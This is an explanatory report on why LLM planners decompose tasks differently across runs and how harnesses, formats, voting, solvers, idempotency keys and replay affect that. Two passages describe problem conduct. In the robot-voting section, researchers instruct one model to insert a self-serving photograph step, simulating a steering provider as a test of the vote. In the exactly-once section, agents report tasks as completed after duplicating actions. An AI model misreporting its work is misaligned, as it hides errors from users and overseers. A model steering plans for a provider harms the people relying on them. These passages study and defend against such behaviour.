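When runs disagree, some of them can still be right. On Mehta's hard questions, 69 combinations of model and question produced four or more different action sequences across ten runs, and in 27 of those combinations at least one run was right. Llama produced four or more sequences on 52 percent of all questions, and its majority answer was still right on nearly three quarters of those.

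In Princeton's reliability tracker, every model likewise solves substantially more tasks at least once than it solves every time. An occasional success is useful only if there is a way to identify it, such as software tests. A majority vote would discard a right answer that appeared in only one run out of ten.

### From answers to decompositions

Mehta's results don't transfer directly to written sub-tasks. A HotpotQA question has one short answer, so if two answers differ in meaning, at least one is wrong. Two different plans can both be right, so disagreement between plans is weaker evidence of a mistake, especially if the comparison counts harmless changes in order or level of detail.

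Mehta's follow-up on 50 software bugs ranked the four models in the same order of consistency as on HotpotQA, but it compared the number of steps per run and did not check whether consistent runs fixed more bugs. Yagubyan's study of office tasks provides better evidence. It found more correct runs when tool sequences were similar, though it also studied actions rather than decompositions.

A filter on plans, like a filter on answers, would miss an error that every run repeats. Planner R from the earlier example, which never includes the notification, would pass the filter every time. Planner P includes the notification in seven runs out of ten. Three of its plans would agree in content 37 percent of the time, and 93 percent of those agreed plans would be complete. A majority vote among the three would produce a complete plan 78 percent of the time. Filtering plans is more practical in one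 way, because a developer can compare three plans before executing any of them, whereas three full runs of the project review would email the attendees up to three times.

Some mistakes are easier to find by examining the request or a single plan. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the outcomes of earlier robot plans to estimate the chance that a new plan would work. They combined this with estimates of how clear and how familiar the task was. On kitchen tasks, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with success, compared with 0.22 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.43 for asking a model whether the instruction was ambiguous.

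Yin and colleagues did not test agreement between runs, so their results don't show whether an ambiguity check works better than comparing runs. But an ambiguity check could flag "everyone who was coming" even if the planner interprets the phrase the same way every time. Comparing runs would miss the ambiguity in that case because the runs would agree.

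## What makes decomposition more consistent, and at what cost?

Lowering the temperature can make a planner's runs more alike, but it doesn't restrict which sub-tasks the planner can write. Other methods restrict the sub-tasks or choose among several attempts. Most experiments on these methods didn't measure whether the sub-tasks stayed the same, so it is not always clear what their results mean for decomposition.

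### Fixing the steps in advance

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage compared agents with and without a harness, software that controls which steps a model can take and when. One task was to calculate the expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. The other was to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. Both tasks had four stages in a fixed order: load the data, check it, calculate or classify, and write a report. Two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, each did both tasks 100 times with the harness and 100 times without it.

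The first version of the harness moved the agent through the stages in order and allowed only one tool at each. It also checked every tool's output and retried a failed stage a limited number of times. Dhage measured reproducibility as the share of runs whose complete record, including the plan the model wrote before starting work, exactly matched the most common record.

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | Harness with a fixed plan format |
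|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contracts | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first harness improved reproducibility in one case, worsened it in two and made no clear difference in the fourth. Dhage reports the three changes as statistically significant, but an ordinary comparison of two proportions clearly supports only Gemma's decline on the contracts (p ≈ 0.01). The p-values are about 0.07 for the improvement and 0.08 for the other decline.

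The harness had little to improve, because the tools, stages and final outputs of successful runs were already almost identical without it. But the model could word its plan freely, so one run might write "load_document" where another wrote "Load Document". These differences caused Gemma's low plan-stability scores, and the reproducibility score depended mostly on how many runs happened to use the same wording.

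The second version required the plan to be a list of stages, each paired with its tool, in a fixed format. If a plan broke the format, the software requested another, up to twice by default, and no tool could run until a plan met the format. Reproducibility rose to 1.00 in three cases. It was 0.98 in the fourth because the model failed to call a required tool in two runs. The paper's abstract, however, gives 1.00 for all four. Agents completed the tasks in at least 97 percent of runs under every condition.

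The final version of the harness used 15 to 17 percent fewer tokens than no harness. It finished 14 to 25 percent sooner with Qwen but took 41 to 47 percent longer with Gemma. The plan format explains only part of Gemma's delay, because the first harness had already slowed it by about 20 percent. Dhage suggests that Gemma had to rewrite its plan more often, but did not count the rewrites. Rewriting also uses tokens, but the plan format increased Gemma's token use by only 4 to 5 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for Qwen, so slow responses from the provider may also have contributed.

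### How much of the gain comes from the design

A person had chosen the stages, their order and their tools before either model saw the tasks. A plan had to fit that sequence to pass the check, so probably only one complete plan could pass. The software then logged the standard stage and tool names instead of the model's own text, so two runs with differently worded plans would leave the same record. Dhage acknowledges that this automatically removes wording from the measurement.

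The scores near 1.00 therefore show that the harness worked as designed, but not that the models planned more consistently. A fairer comparison would convert the free-text plans from the other two conditions into the same standard form. Those plans would probably then score much higher too, since the tools and stages hardly varied. Knowing how often a model's first plan failed the check would also show how much the models' own plans still varied.

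A harness like this can still prevent mistakes. For the project-review request, one that required all five sub-tasks would reject run C before the assistant moved the meeting. But the developer has to know the right sub-tasks in advance. If they forgot the notification, the harness would make every run omit it. Dhage did not test tasks that branch or require judgment, where nobody can specify the steps beforehand.

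An earlier experiment, in *R-LAM* (2026), has a similar limitation. A language model ran a five-step machine-learning workflow with and without a layer of software that controlled and recorded each action. The layer reduced variation between runs from 1 to 0 on a yes-or-no measure, and the finished classifier's accuracy stayed at 0.9877. The layer therefore made the execution repeatable, which is useful for checking scientific work. But each experiment had only five to ten runs, and the model chose the correct five steps in both conditions, so the test gives no evidence that the layer made the decomposition more consistent.

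### Reusing a known structure

A planner can also look up how to divide a request instead of working it out each time. For their Prism system, Liao and colleagues built a reference set of 429 common intents in 27 domains. Each entry lists the intent's elements and which of them depend on others. GPT-4o proposed the dependencies, and people checked them by looking for counterexamples, such as a case where someone could sensibly choose a trip's activities before its destination.

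When a request arrives, a language model tries to match it to an intent in the set. If it finds a match, the system reuses the stored elements and dependencies. Otherwise, the system retrieves the most similar intents and gives them to the model as examples for writing a new structure. Repeated runs should therefore produce the same structure for a familiar request, as long as the model picks the same intent each time. The structure of an unfamiliar request can vary more. Lee and colleagues' desktop planner reuses stored plans in a similar way.

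Liao and colleagues measured whether Prism asked users clarifying questions in a sensible order, but they did not repeat requests to test consistency. On complex requests, the best version had logical conflicts between its questions at a rate of 11.5 percent, compared with 30 to 51.5 percent for three other systems based on the same Llama model. A separate agent created an average of 2.28 unnecessary sub-tasks when it carried out the clarified complex requests, and 3.38 when it had only the original requests.

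The reference set alone does not explain those results, because Prism also used further training and the users' answers to its questions. Answering takes effort, since Prism asked roughly six questions over one or two turns on complex requests. That may be worthwhile for planning a trip, but many users would rather not answer that many questions for a simpler task such as moving a meeting.

### Combining several samples

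In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) had a model write five outputs for each request and chose one by vote. Their software discarded any output that broke the required format or used an action that didn't exist. It converted the rest into a canonical form, so that, for example, two lists of the same goals in different orders counted as the same answer. It then returned an output from the largest group of matching outputs.

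The tests used simulated household tasks, including 338 in which the model had to break an instruction into intermediate goals. OpenPangu-7B succeeded on 40.6 percent of these 338 tasks with a single output and 73.3 percent with the method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 58.0 to 63.0 percent. Some of the gain may come from better prompts. The paper says the method leaves the prompts unchanged, but elsewhere it credits the improvements to "structured prompts and SSC".

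OpenPangu probably gained more because it made more formatting errors to begin with. In a related test where the models wrote individual actions, voting reduced OpenPangu's rate of unreadable outputs from 8.9 to 0.7 percent and invented content from 12.5 to 5.9 percent, but missing steps rose from 51.8 to 58.5 percent. Some outputs that were previously unreadable may have become readable but incomplete.

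Xu and colleagues measured success, not agreement between runs, but the effect of voting on agreement can be calculated for a simple case. Planner P from the earlier example includes the notification in 70 percent of its runs. If the runs are independent, two single plans agree on whether to include it 58 percent of the time. A vote among five plans includes it 84 percent of the time, and two such votes agree 73 percent of the time. If the planner included the notification in only 30 percent of runs, voting would raise agreement by the same amount, but the share of complete plans would fall from 30 to 16 percent.

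The choice of canonical form can change which plan wins the vote. Suppose the five samples are run A, run B, a plan that lists the attendees after moving the meeting, and two copies of run C. If different orders count as different plans, run C wins with two votes. If the software compares only the dependencies, the first three samples count as the same complete plan, which wins by three votes to two. The method also requires five outputs for every request, which is practical when the plan is short but less so when the model reasons at length first.

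### Adding rules to a language planner

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* describes SCLPlan, a robot planner that combines a language model with a conventional planning program. An engineer first writes formal rules for what each action requires and changes. The language model translates the user's request into a goal, and the program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. If the program finds none, or an action fails, the language model proposes the next action. The program then checks whether that action is possible and adds any missing steps, such as opening a fridge before taking something out.

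The table gives the average success rate on the ten household tasks, each run ten times. The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation between runs of the same task. The last two columns give the standard deviation in the number of steps.

| Model | Success, model alone | Success, SCLPlan | Variation in steps, model alone | Variation in steps, SCLPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.32 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
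| Llama 8B | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.77 ± 0.39 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 ± 0.39 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

With the rules, the two GPT models became more successful and more consistent. The two smallest models succeeded far more often but became less consistent, because without the rules they had failed nearly every time, which few users would prefer. The paper says repeatability improved on every measure for the stronger models. That is not quite right for Llama 70B, whose success became steadier but whose number of steps varied slightly more.

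All of GPT-4o's runs succeeded, but the number of steps varied, so it must have reached the goal in different ways on at least some tasks. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean that its plans were identical.

### The form of the plan

A plan's format can affect how reliably an executor completes it. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, compared four formats on website tasks:

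- a numbered list of sub-goals
- a checklist of requirements in no particular order
- pseudocode, which looks like a simple computer program
- a narrative in ordinary prose

The researchers chose 158 tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate planner. For each new attempt, one model wrote a plan based on the goal and a picture of the starting screen, and an executor followed it. The planner ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the executor at zero, so most of the variation probably came from the plan. They ran each task five times in each format.

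To separate what an agent can do from how reliably it does it, Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two parts:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{share of tasks ever solved} \times \text{consistency on those tasks}$$

Consistency here is the share of runs that succeed, counting only tasks that the agent solved at least once. For example, if an agent attempts three tasks five times each, solves one task in two of its five runs, and never solves the others, its consistency is 40 percent. Its overall success rate is 2 out of 15, or 13.3 percent, which is the share of tasks it solved at least once (33.3 percent) multiplied by its consistency.

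The share of tasks solved at least once and the consistency on those tasks both depend on the number of runs. With five runs, consistency can't be below 20 percent, because a task counts only if the agent solves it at least once. More runs would probably add tasks that the agent rarely solves, which would raise the share and lower the consistency.

The table shows the two parts for each model when it acted as both planner and executor.

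| Model | List | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% × 42% | 4.4% × 35% | 4.4% × 34% | 5.1% × 75% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 2.5% × 85% | 5.1% × 75% | 3.2% × 80% | 3.8% × 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% × 53% | 7.6% × 58% | 8.2% × 43% | 7.6% × 73% |

Narrative plans gave the most consistent success for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini but the least consistent for Qwen. The percentages are based on very few tasks, since 5.1 percent of 158 is eight. For GPT-4.1-mini, the 95 percent intervals for consistency barely overlap, at 40 to 72 percent with lists and 71 to 89 percent with narratives. Most of the other differences are less certain, and the best format also changed when different models wrote and executed the plan.

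The Qwen results show why consistency is a poor target by itself. Lists gave the highest consistency, at 85 percent, but the lowest overall success rate, at 2.1 percent. Qwen solved four tasks with lists and eight with checklists, which had an overall success rate of 3.8 percent.

The study also doesn't show whether any format makes a planner write the same sub-tasks more often. A checklist would make decompositions easier to compare because its order doesn't matter, so harmless swaps like the one between runs A and B would not count as differences.

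### What constraint costs in flexibility

Strict formats can also cause failures. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) had ten models answer math and common-sense questions with no plan, with a free-form plan, and with a plan in a format required by CrewAI, a popular agent framework. On one set of grade-school math problems, Qwen-7B scored 13.0 percent with no plan, 28.7 percent with a free-form plan and 3.4 percent with the required format. It broke the format on 84.7 percent of those problems. The largest drop for any model was 32 percentage points.

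Orogat and colleagues conclude that weaker models lose accuracy mainly because of formatting failures, not reasoning errors. Formatting failures can't explain why GPT-4.1's score on a harder set of math problems fell from 86 to 60 percent, because it never broke the format. A free-form plan reduced its score only to 84 percent, so something else about the required format, or the way the framework used the plan, must have interfered.

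Newer models handled the format much better. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 always followed it, and their accuracy fell by at most 3 points. But requiring a plan made the GPT-5.6 models take 2.5 to 4 times as long, and Claude Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long. The models could mostly answer these questions without a plan, so requiring one may be more worthwhile on tasks that need it.

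Fixing a plan at the start also prevents the agent from adapting it. Zambrano and colleagues compared their fixed lists with an agent that revised its list at every step. With Gemini, the revising agent was less consistent (39 percent compared with 53), but it solved more of the tasks at least once (9.5 percent compared with 5.7) and had a slightly higher overall success rate (3.7 percent compared with 3.0). Qwen showed the same pattern, while GPT-4.1-mini did equally well both ways. The revising agent used a single model to plan and act, so revision may not be the only reason for the difference.

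Formal rules are most useful when an engineer can describe the whole task. In SCLPlan, the planning program supplied about 80 percent of the actions on simple household tasks but only 2 to 6 percent on 16 harder ones, such as "Cook an egg." The rules still helped on the harder tasks because the program could correct many of the language model's impossible actions, and success with GPT-4o rose from 31 to 94 percent. In a separate test with a real robot, the planning program alone completed three of ten tasks, the language model alone completed five, and SCLPlan completed all ten. One task required the robot to ask a person about a missing bag, and nobody could have written rules for every possible reply.

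The most rigid approach is to have a model write the workflow once, as ordinary code. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tested this on 400 requests that each required choosing a software function and filling in its arguments. The code gave the same output every time, while calling a model for each request was 95 percent reproducible at temperature zero. Writing the code used about as many tokens as calling the model for 17 requests, and running it used none. But for 4 percent of the requests, the model failed to write code that gave the right answer.

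Code alone extracted only 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly from invoices, whose layout and wording vary. When the code called a language model to read each field, accuracy rose to 80.0 percent, the same as using the model directly. The order of the steps stayed fixed, but the model's readings could vary again. Trooskens and colleagues recommend leaving the workflow to an agent when nobody can specify it in advance. For example, fixed code for the project review would notify the attendees every time, but it could handle a user who added "and if next week is too busy, ask Dana to run it without me" only if the developer had anticipated that request.

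A less restrictive option is to let the planner vary and accept any result that has a set of required properties chosen in advance. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose this in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. For the project review, the check might require that the plan includes all five things, moves the meeting before notifying anyone, and sends the message to the right people. It would accept runs A and B and reject run C. No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and someone still has to choose the right properties. The check also has to happen before any step that the system can't undo, such as sending emails.

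## When is varying decomposition acceptable in an automated system?

Variation in a decomposition is acceptable when it makes no difference to the person or program that uses the decomposition next. A colleague carrying out the project-review plan will send the same emails whether the sub-task says "Notify the attendees" or "Message those people", but a program that uses the text of a sub-task to look up a saved result will treat the two wordings as different tasks.

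Mandl and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They list the properties of a result that later steps use, written π, and call two results *y* and *y′* equivalent if those properties match:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

In one example, a coding agent has to make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers. The properties that matter include the test results, any new software libraries and the files changed, but not comments or code structure. Two runs write different code with the same properties, so they count as equivalent. Another run also works but uses an unapproved library, so an automatic check rejects it. These judgments are reliable only if the list of properties is complete. If nobody specified whether to accept account numbers in lowercase, one run might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass.

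The table applies the idea to a decomposition.

| What uses the decomposition next | What can vary | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Wording, harmless changes of order, level of detail | What to do, for whom and when |
| A language-model executor | Most wording, though a new phrase may change its actions | The same, plus any detail it can't recover from the request |
| A parser | Text outside the fields it reads | The field names and their values |
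| A cache that looks up results by exact text | Nothing | Every character |
| A vote between machines | Whatever the comparison ignores | Whatever the comparison counts |
| An audit | Other runs of the same request | The record of the run that took place |

A complete record is usually enough for an audit, even if the model's output varies between runs. Mandl and colleagues propose saving the input, the settings, the steps taken and the results of every check, so that an auditor can see why the system accepted a result without having to run the model again.

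*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an auditor to repeat the run. A live rerun calls the tools again, so a difference may come from new data rather than from the agent. A controlled replay supplies fixed tool responses, but it needs a rule for handling requests that the agent didn't make the first time.

### A vote between robot planners

The multi-robot planner of Keramat and colleagues runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for organizations that know each other but may not fully trust each other. A blockchain is a record that several computers keep jointly. The programs stored on it, called smart contracts, work only if every computer that runs them gets the same result. If each computer asked a language model for a plan, they could get different plans and fail to agree. Keramat and colleagues therefore keep the models outside the blockchain, in a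 separate network called an oracle, which submits a single plan:

1. A user sends a request in ordinary language, and a smart contract records it.
2. Four models, from Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each write a plan as a list of robots and skills, such as "Vulcan: Paint".
3. A program compares every pair of plans and adds up each plan's similarity scores.
4. It multiplies each total by the model's reputation, which is the average of its earlier totals, and picks the plan with the highest result.
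5. A smart contract stores that plan permanently, and another assigns the sub-tasks. Each robot starts when the one before it signals that it has finished.

The comparison uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{similarity}(P_1,P_2) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(P_1,P_2)|}{\max(|P_1|,|P_2|)}$$

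Suppose three models write the same five-step plan and a fourth model adds a photograph as a sixth step. The fourth plan has a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83, with each of the others. If each plan's total includes its similarity to itself, the three matching plans each total 3.83 and the fourth totals 3.5. One of the three matching plans therefore wins if the models have equal reputations.

The test had 30 requests, each with a correct plan that people had checked, and three simulated robots with three skills each. Keramat and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to always include a photograph of the object, to imitate a provider that steers the robots for its own purposes. Claude's plans scored lower on LCS than the other models' plans, and its reputation fell as the test went on. Two measures that ignore order, one based on embeddings and one on word frequencies, hardly distinguished its plans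 from the rest. The models responded in about 2.0 seconds on average, and the simulated robots completed every sub-task.

Keramat and colleagues adjusted the robots, the skills and the models' temperature so that each request would have only one valid plan. Any plan that differs from it is then a mistake, as in the Minecraft test in *BAR*, so the voting method doesn't need a way to identify harmless differences. Adjusting the temperature is an odd way to do this, because it changes how much the models' plans vary but not how many plans would work.

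Harmless differences in order can split this vote when a request has several valid plans, just as they can split a vote among one model's own samples. Suppose two models write run C for the project review, a third writes run A, and a fourth writes run B. The similarity between A and B is 0.8, and the similarity between either of them and C is 0.6. Each copy of C then totals 3.2, while A and B total 3.0 each, so C, the incomplete plan, wins if the models have equal reputations.

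The vote also picks a winner even when the plans barely agree. If the four plans had nothing in common, they would tie at 1 and the model with the best reputation would win. For a factory robot, it would be safer to set a minimum similarity and ask a person when no plan reaches it.

A fixed program at least chooses the same winner whenever it receives the same plans and reputations. Letting the models negotiate would add another source of variation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents exchanged messages to settle on a number. Larger groups agreed less often, and a single disruptive agent made agreement collapse. The agents used small Qwen3 models, so stronger models may do better.

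### Letting a solver choose the services

A system can also limit variation by giving the model a smaller part of the job. *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for future mobile networks in which a language model translates the request and conventional algorithms select the services.

Suppose an operator asks for cloud gaming with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. The model writes this as a formal set of requirements. A program checks the format and returns any errors to the model, for up to five attempts. A constraint solver then looks for the cheapest service that meets every requirement. It accepts "Pro Gaming", which has a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds, and rejects "Casual Gaming", which has a delay of 50 to 100. Finally, the program finds the cheapest set of infrastructure components that together supply everything the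 service needs (a weighted set-cover problem). Here, these are a network slice, computing capacity near the user and a transport link.

These algorithms should choose the same services every time if they are given the same requirements and catalog and break ties consistently. But in the robot system, the models write the sub-tasks themselves, so the vote has to handle any differences.

Martins and colleagues report 930 runs with six GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, but their counts for each test add up to 990. Each model received every input five times at temperature zero. The system succeeded in 97 percent of runs with structured input and in an average of 90 percent with input in ordinary language. It rejected every impossible request.

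These success rates do not measure whether runs matched. When a request gave only numerical limits, any service in the right family counted as correct, so two successful runs could have ordered different services. The figures also imply some inconsistency. GPT-5 succeeded in 95 percent of its runs on deliberately misleading requests, apparently 19 out of 20. Each request was run five times, so GPT-5 must have failed once on a request it handled correctly the other four times.

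Most failures came from the step that extracts requirements. When a request mentioned "ultra-low latency" next to frame rate, which the catalog doesn't cover, GPT-5 sometimes dropped both. The solver then found the right services for an incomplete set of requirements. Giving the models a list of the properties in the catalog raised success on misleading requests from 61 to 87 percent.

### Runs that do not finish

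Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, had language-model agents test a car's touchscreen system. The agents receive a one-sentence description of a test, look at the screen, tap through the menus and report whether the feature works. The researchers ran six tests five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Correct verdict | "Works" | "Defect" | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | Works | 5 | 0 | 0 |
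| Bluetooth switch | Works | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| System settings | Works | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Search for the Seats app | Works | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wi-Fi access point switch | Works | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language selection | Defect | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 30 runs, 25 (83.3 percent) gave the most common result for their test, and 24 gave the correct one. Failure to finish was the main kind of variation and accounted for four of the six incorrect results. The Wi-Fi test produced one "works" and two "defects", although Azevedo and colleagues say that runs never gave conflicting verdicts.

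They also found that longer tests were less stable. The language selection test was an exception, averaging 67 model calls but getting the same verdict every time. That verdict may have been easy to repeat, because the system reported defects too readily. In the main evaluation of 30 tests, 8 of its 13 defect reports were wrong. The five language selection runs must also have taken different steps to reach the same verdict, because their number of model calls had a standard deviation of 18.

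Whether an unfinished run is acceptable depends on what the system did before it stopped. In overnight testing, an unfinished run does little harm because the error is easy to see and someone can repeat the test the next day. In the project review, a run that stopped after moving the meeting would leave the attendees with the wrong time.

### How variation builds up over several stages

Small amounts of variation add up when one automated stage feeds the next. If a system has *n* stages, and each independently repeats its usual output with probability *r*, the probability that all of them repeat is

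$$r^n$$

If each of ten stages repeats with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten repeat is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. For all ten to repeat 95 percent of the time, each stage would have to repeat about 99.5 percent of the time. The formula still works if a difference in one stage tends to cause differences in later ones, provided that *r* is the chance that a stage repeats when every earlier stage has repeated.

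The 60 percent figure includes harmless differences. If four out of five differences are only in wording, and the system converts each output to a canonical form before passing it on, each stage gives an equivalent output 99 percent of the time. All ten stages do so together about 90 percent of the time.

Saving results between stages also helps. In Mandl and colleagues' design, a result that passes its check becomes a fixed starting point for the next stage. If the seventh stage fails, the system resumes from the accepted result of the sixth instead of rerunning the first six stages, whose results could vary again.

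### When a retry writes a new plan

Starting again is riskier when the system has already acted on the outside world. Suppose the assistant moves the project review and sends the message, but the connection fails before the mail service confirms it. If the software then requests a new plan, the planner may no longer find a review on Friday, or it may write and send everyone a second message.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action after this kind of failure. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 25,930 runs in total, using simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar tasks. They normally had instructions to perform every action exactly once.

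When a confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, and duplicated it in only 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent a new request, and then both arrived. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74 percent. No error appears in that case, so the agent has no reason to check. Users might not learn of the duplicates, since agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that produced one.

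Checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Waiting longer before checking helped, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waits of up to an hour still left duplicates in 16 percent of runs.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries it out only once. When every service that needed keys accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The agent has to reuse the same key when it retries. In tests with delayed requests, Li found no duplicates among 432 retries with the original key. In two other retries the agent made up a new key, and both produced a duplicate.

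Li's agents continued the same task after an error, so the experiment did not test what happens when a system starts over with a new plan. A new plan could easily change the key, which *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates from the agent, the type of action, its content and the time window. If the new plan rewords the email, even in a way that doesn't matter to readers, the key changes, the mail service treats the email as a new message, and everyone gets a second email.

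It is safer to create the key once, when the system approves the plan, and store it with the sub-task. The system should also store the exact message, because some services reject a repeated key if the details have changed. Some actions can also be written so that repeating them is harmless. Setting the meeting to Tuesday at 10am twice has the same effect as setting it once, but moving it a week later twice shifts it by two weeks.

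### Storing and testing the approved plan

If the system stores the whole approved plan, it can resume at the first unconfirmed sub-task without calling the planner again. *Good to Go* (2026) similarly records the tool calls from one run of an agent on a recurring task and replays them later, going back to the ordinary agent if the recording or replay fails. The tool sequence was the same in 100 consecutive replays, as expected when no model is choosing the steps. Azevedo and colleagues can also replay an agent's taps on a new version of the car's software, so a model is needed only to judge the final screen.

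Stored plans can go out of date. Replaying one that books the same slot as last time could cause a conflict, so the assistant should store the steps but check the calendar again. If the new slot differs from one the user approved, the assistant should ask before moving the meeting.

Developers also need to test whether a new model or prompt has changed the plan in a way that matters. The test should ignore differences in wording, check the required steps and their dependencies, and require an exact match for critical arguments such as recipients, dates and amounts.

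*Chronicle* (2026) turns a recorded failure into a test that runs new code at selected steps and uses recorded responses for the rest. It also counts the calls to each recorded step, which can reveal a missing or extra call. When it replayed everything from the record, it reproduced each of six failures identically 20 times without calling a model.

Some disagreements between plans should stop the process. For an important request, the system could proceed only if several plans agree on the steps and critical arguments. *An Intent Translation Framework for Internet of Things* (Gu, Jeong and Shim, 2026), a draft proposal for network management, limits how many times a system can retry a failed translation. Once it reaches the limit, the system marks the result as a "degraded intent" and records what went wrong, so that a person can review it before it takes effect.

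Li's experiment gives some evidence that asking a human operator helps. In runs where an action had at least partly taken effect, or was about to, the strongest models asked the operator 87 percent of the time when they had no way to check whether it had, and duplicated the action 13 percent of the time. When they could check, they duplicated it 28 to 31 percent of the time, because the checks often missed requests that had not arrived yet.

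### How much variation to allow

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. When a coding assistant suggests a change, a programmer can reject it, so an inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance. When an unattended agent issues a refund, its decision is final. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

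The argument depends on people checking the work. Someone who read only the final reports in Li's experiment would have missed most of the duplicates. To make up for an inconsistent planner, a reviewer needs to see either the plan before it runs or the actions afterwards.

Autonomy can also differ between steps of the same task. AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk and reversibility into those it can take alone, those it should report and those that need approval. Mandl and colleagues make a similar recommendation, based on how easy a result is to check and whether its effects can be undone.

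| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Allow wide variation and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review them all or a sample |
| Irreversible | Allow little variation and check strictly before acting | Require human approval, or don't use a language model for the step |

In the project review example, the assistant could find a slot and move the meeting by itself, since both steps are easy to check and a wrong move is easy to reverse before anyone has heard about it. It can't take back an email, so a program should check the recipients and the new time before the assistant sends one. If it isn't clear whether "everyone who was coming" includes people who declined, the assistant should ask.

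In open-ended work, variation can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool would be consistent but ineffective if it gave the same ideas every time. An agent that can take different routes may also handle unexpected obstacles better, so they suggest leaving the consistency of its actions out of the overall score when flexibility matters. Some requirements still apply to every run. Someone organizing a team retreat might want five different plans to choose from, but all five should stay within the budget.
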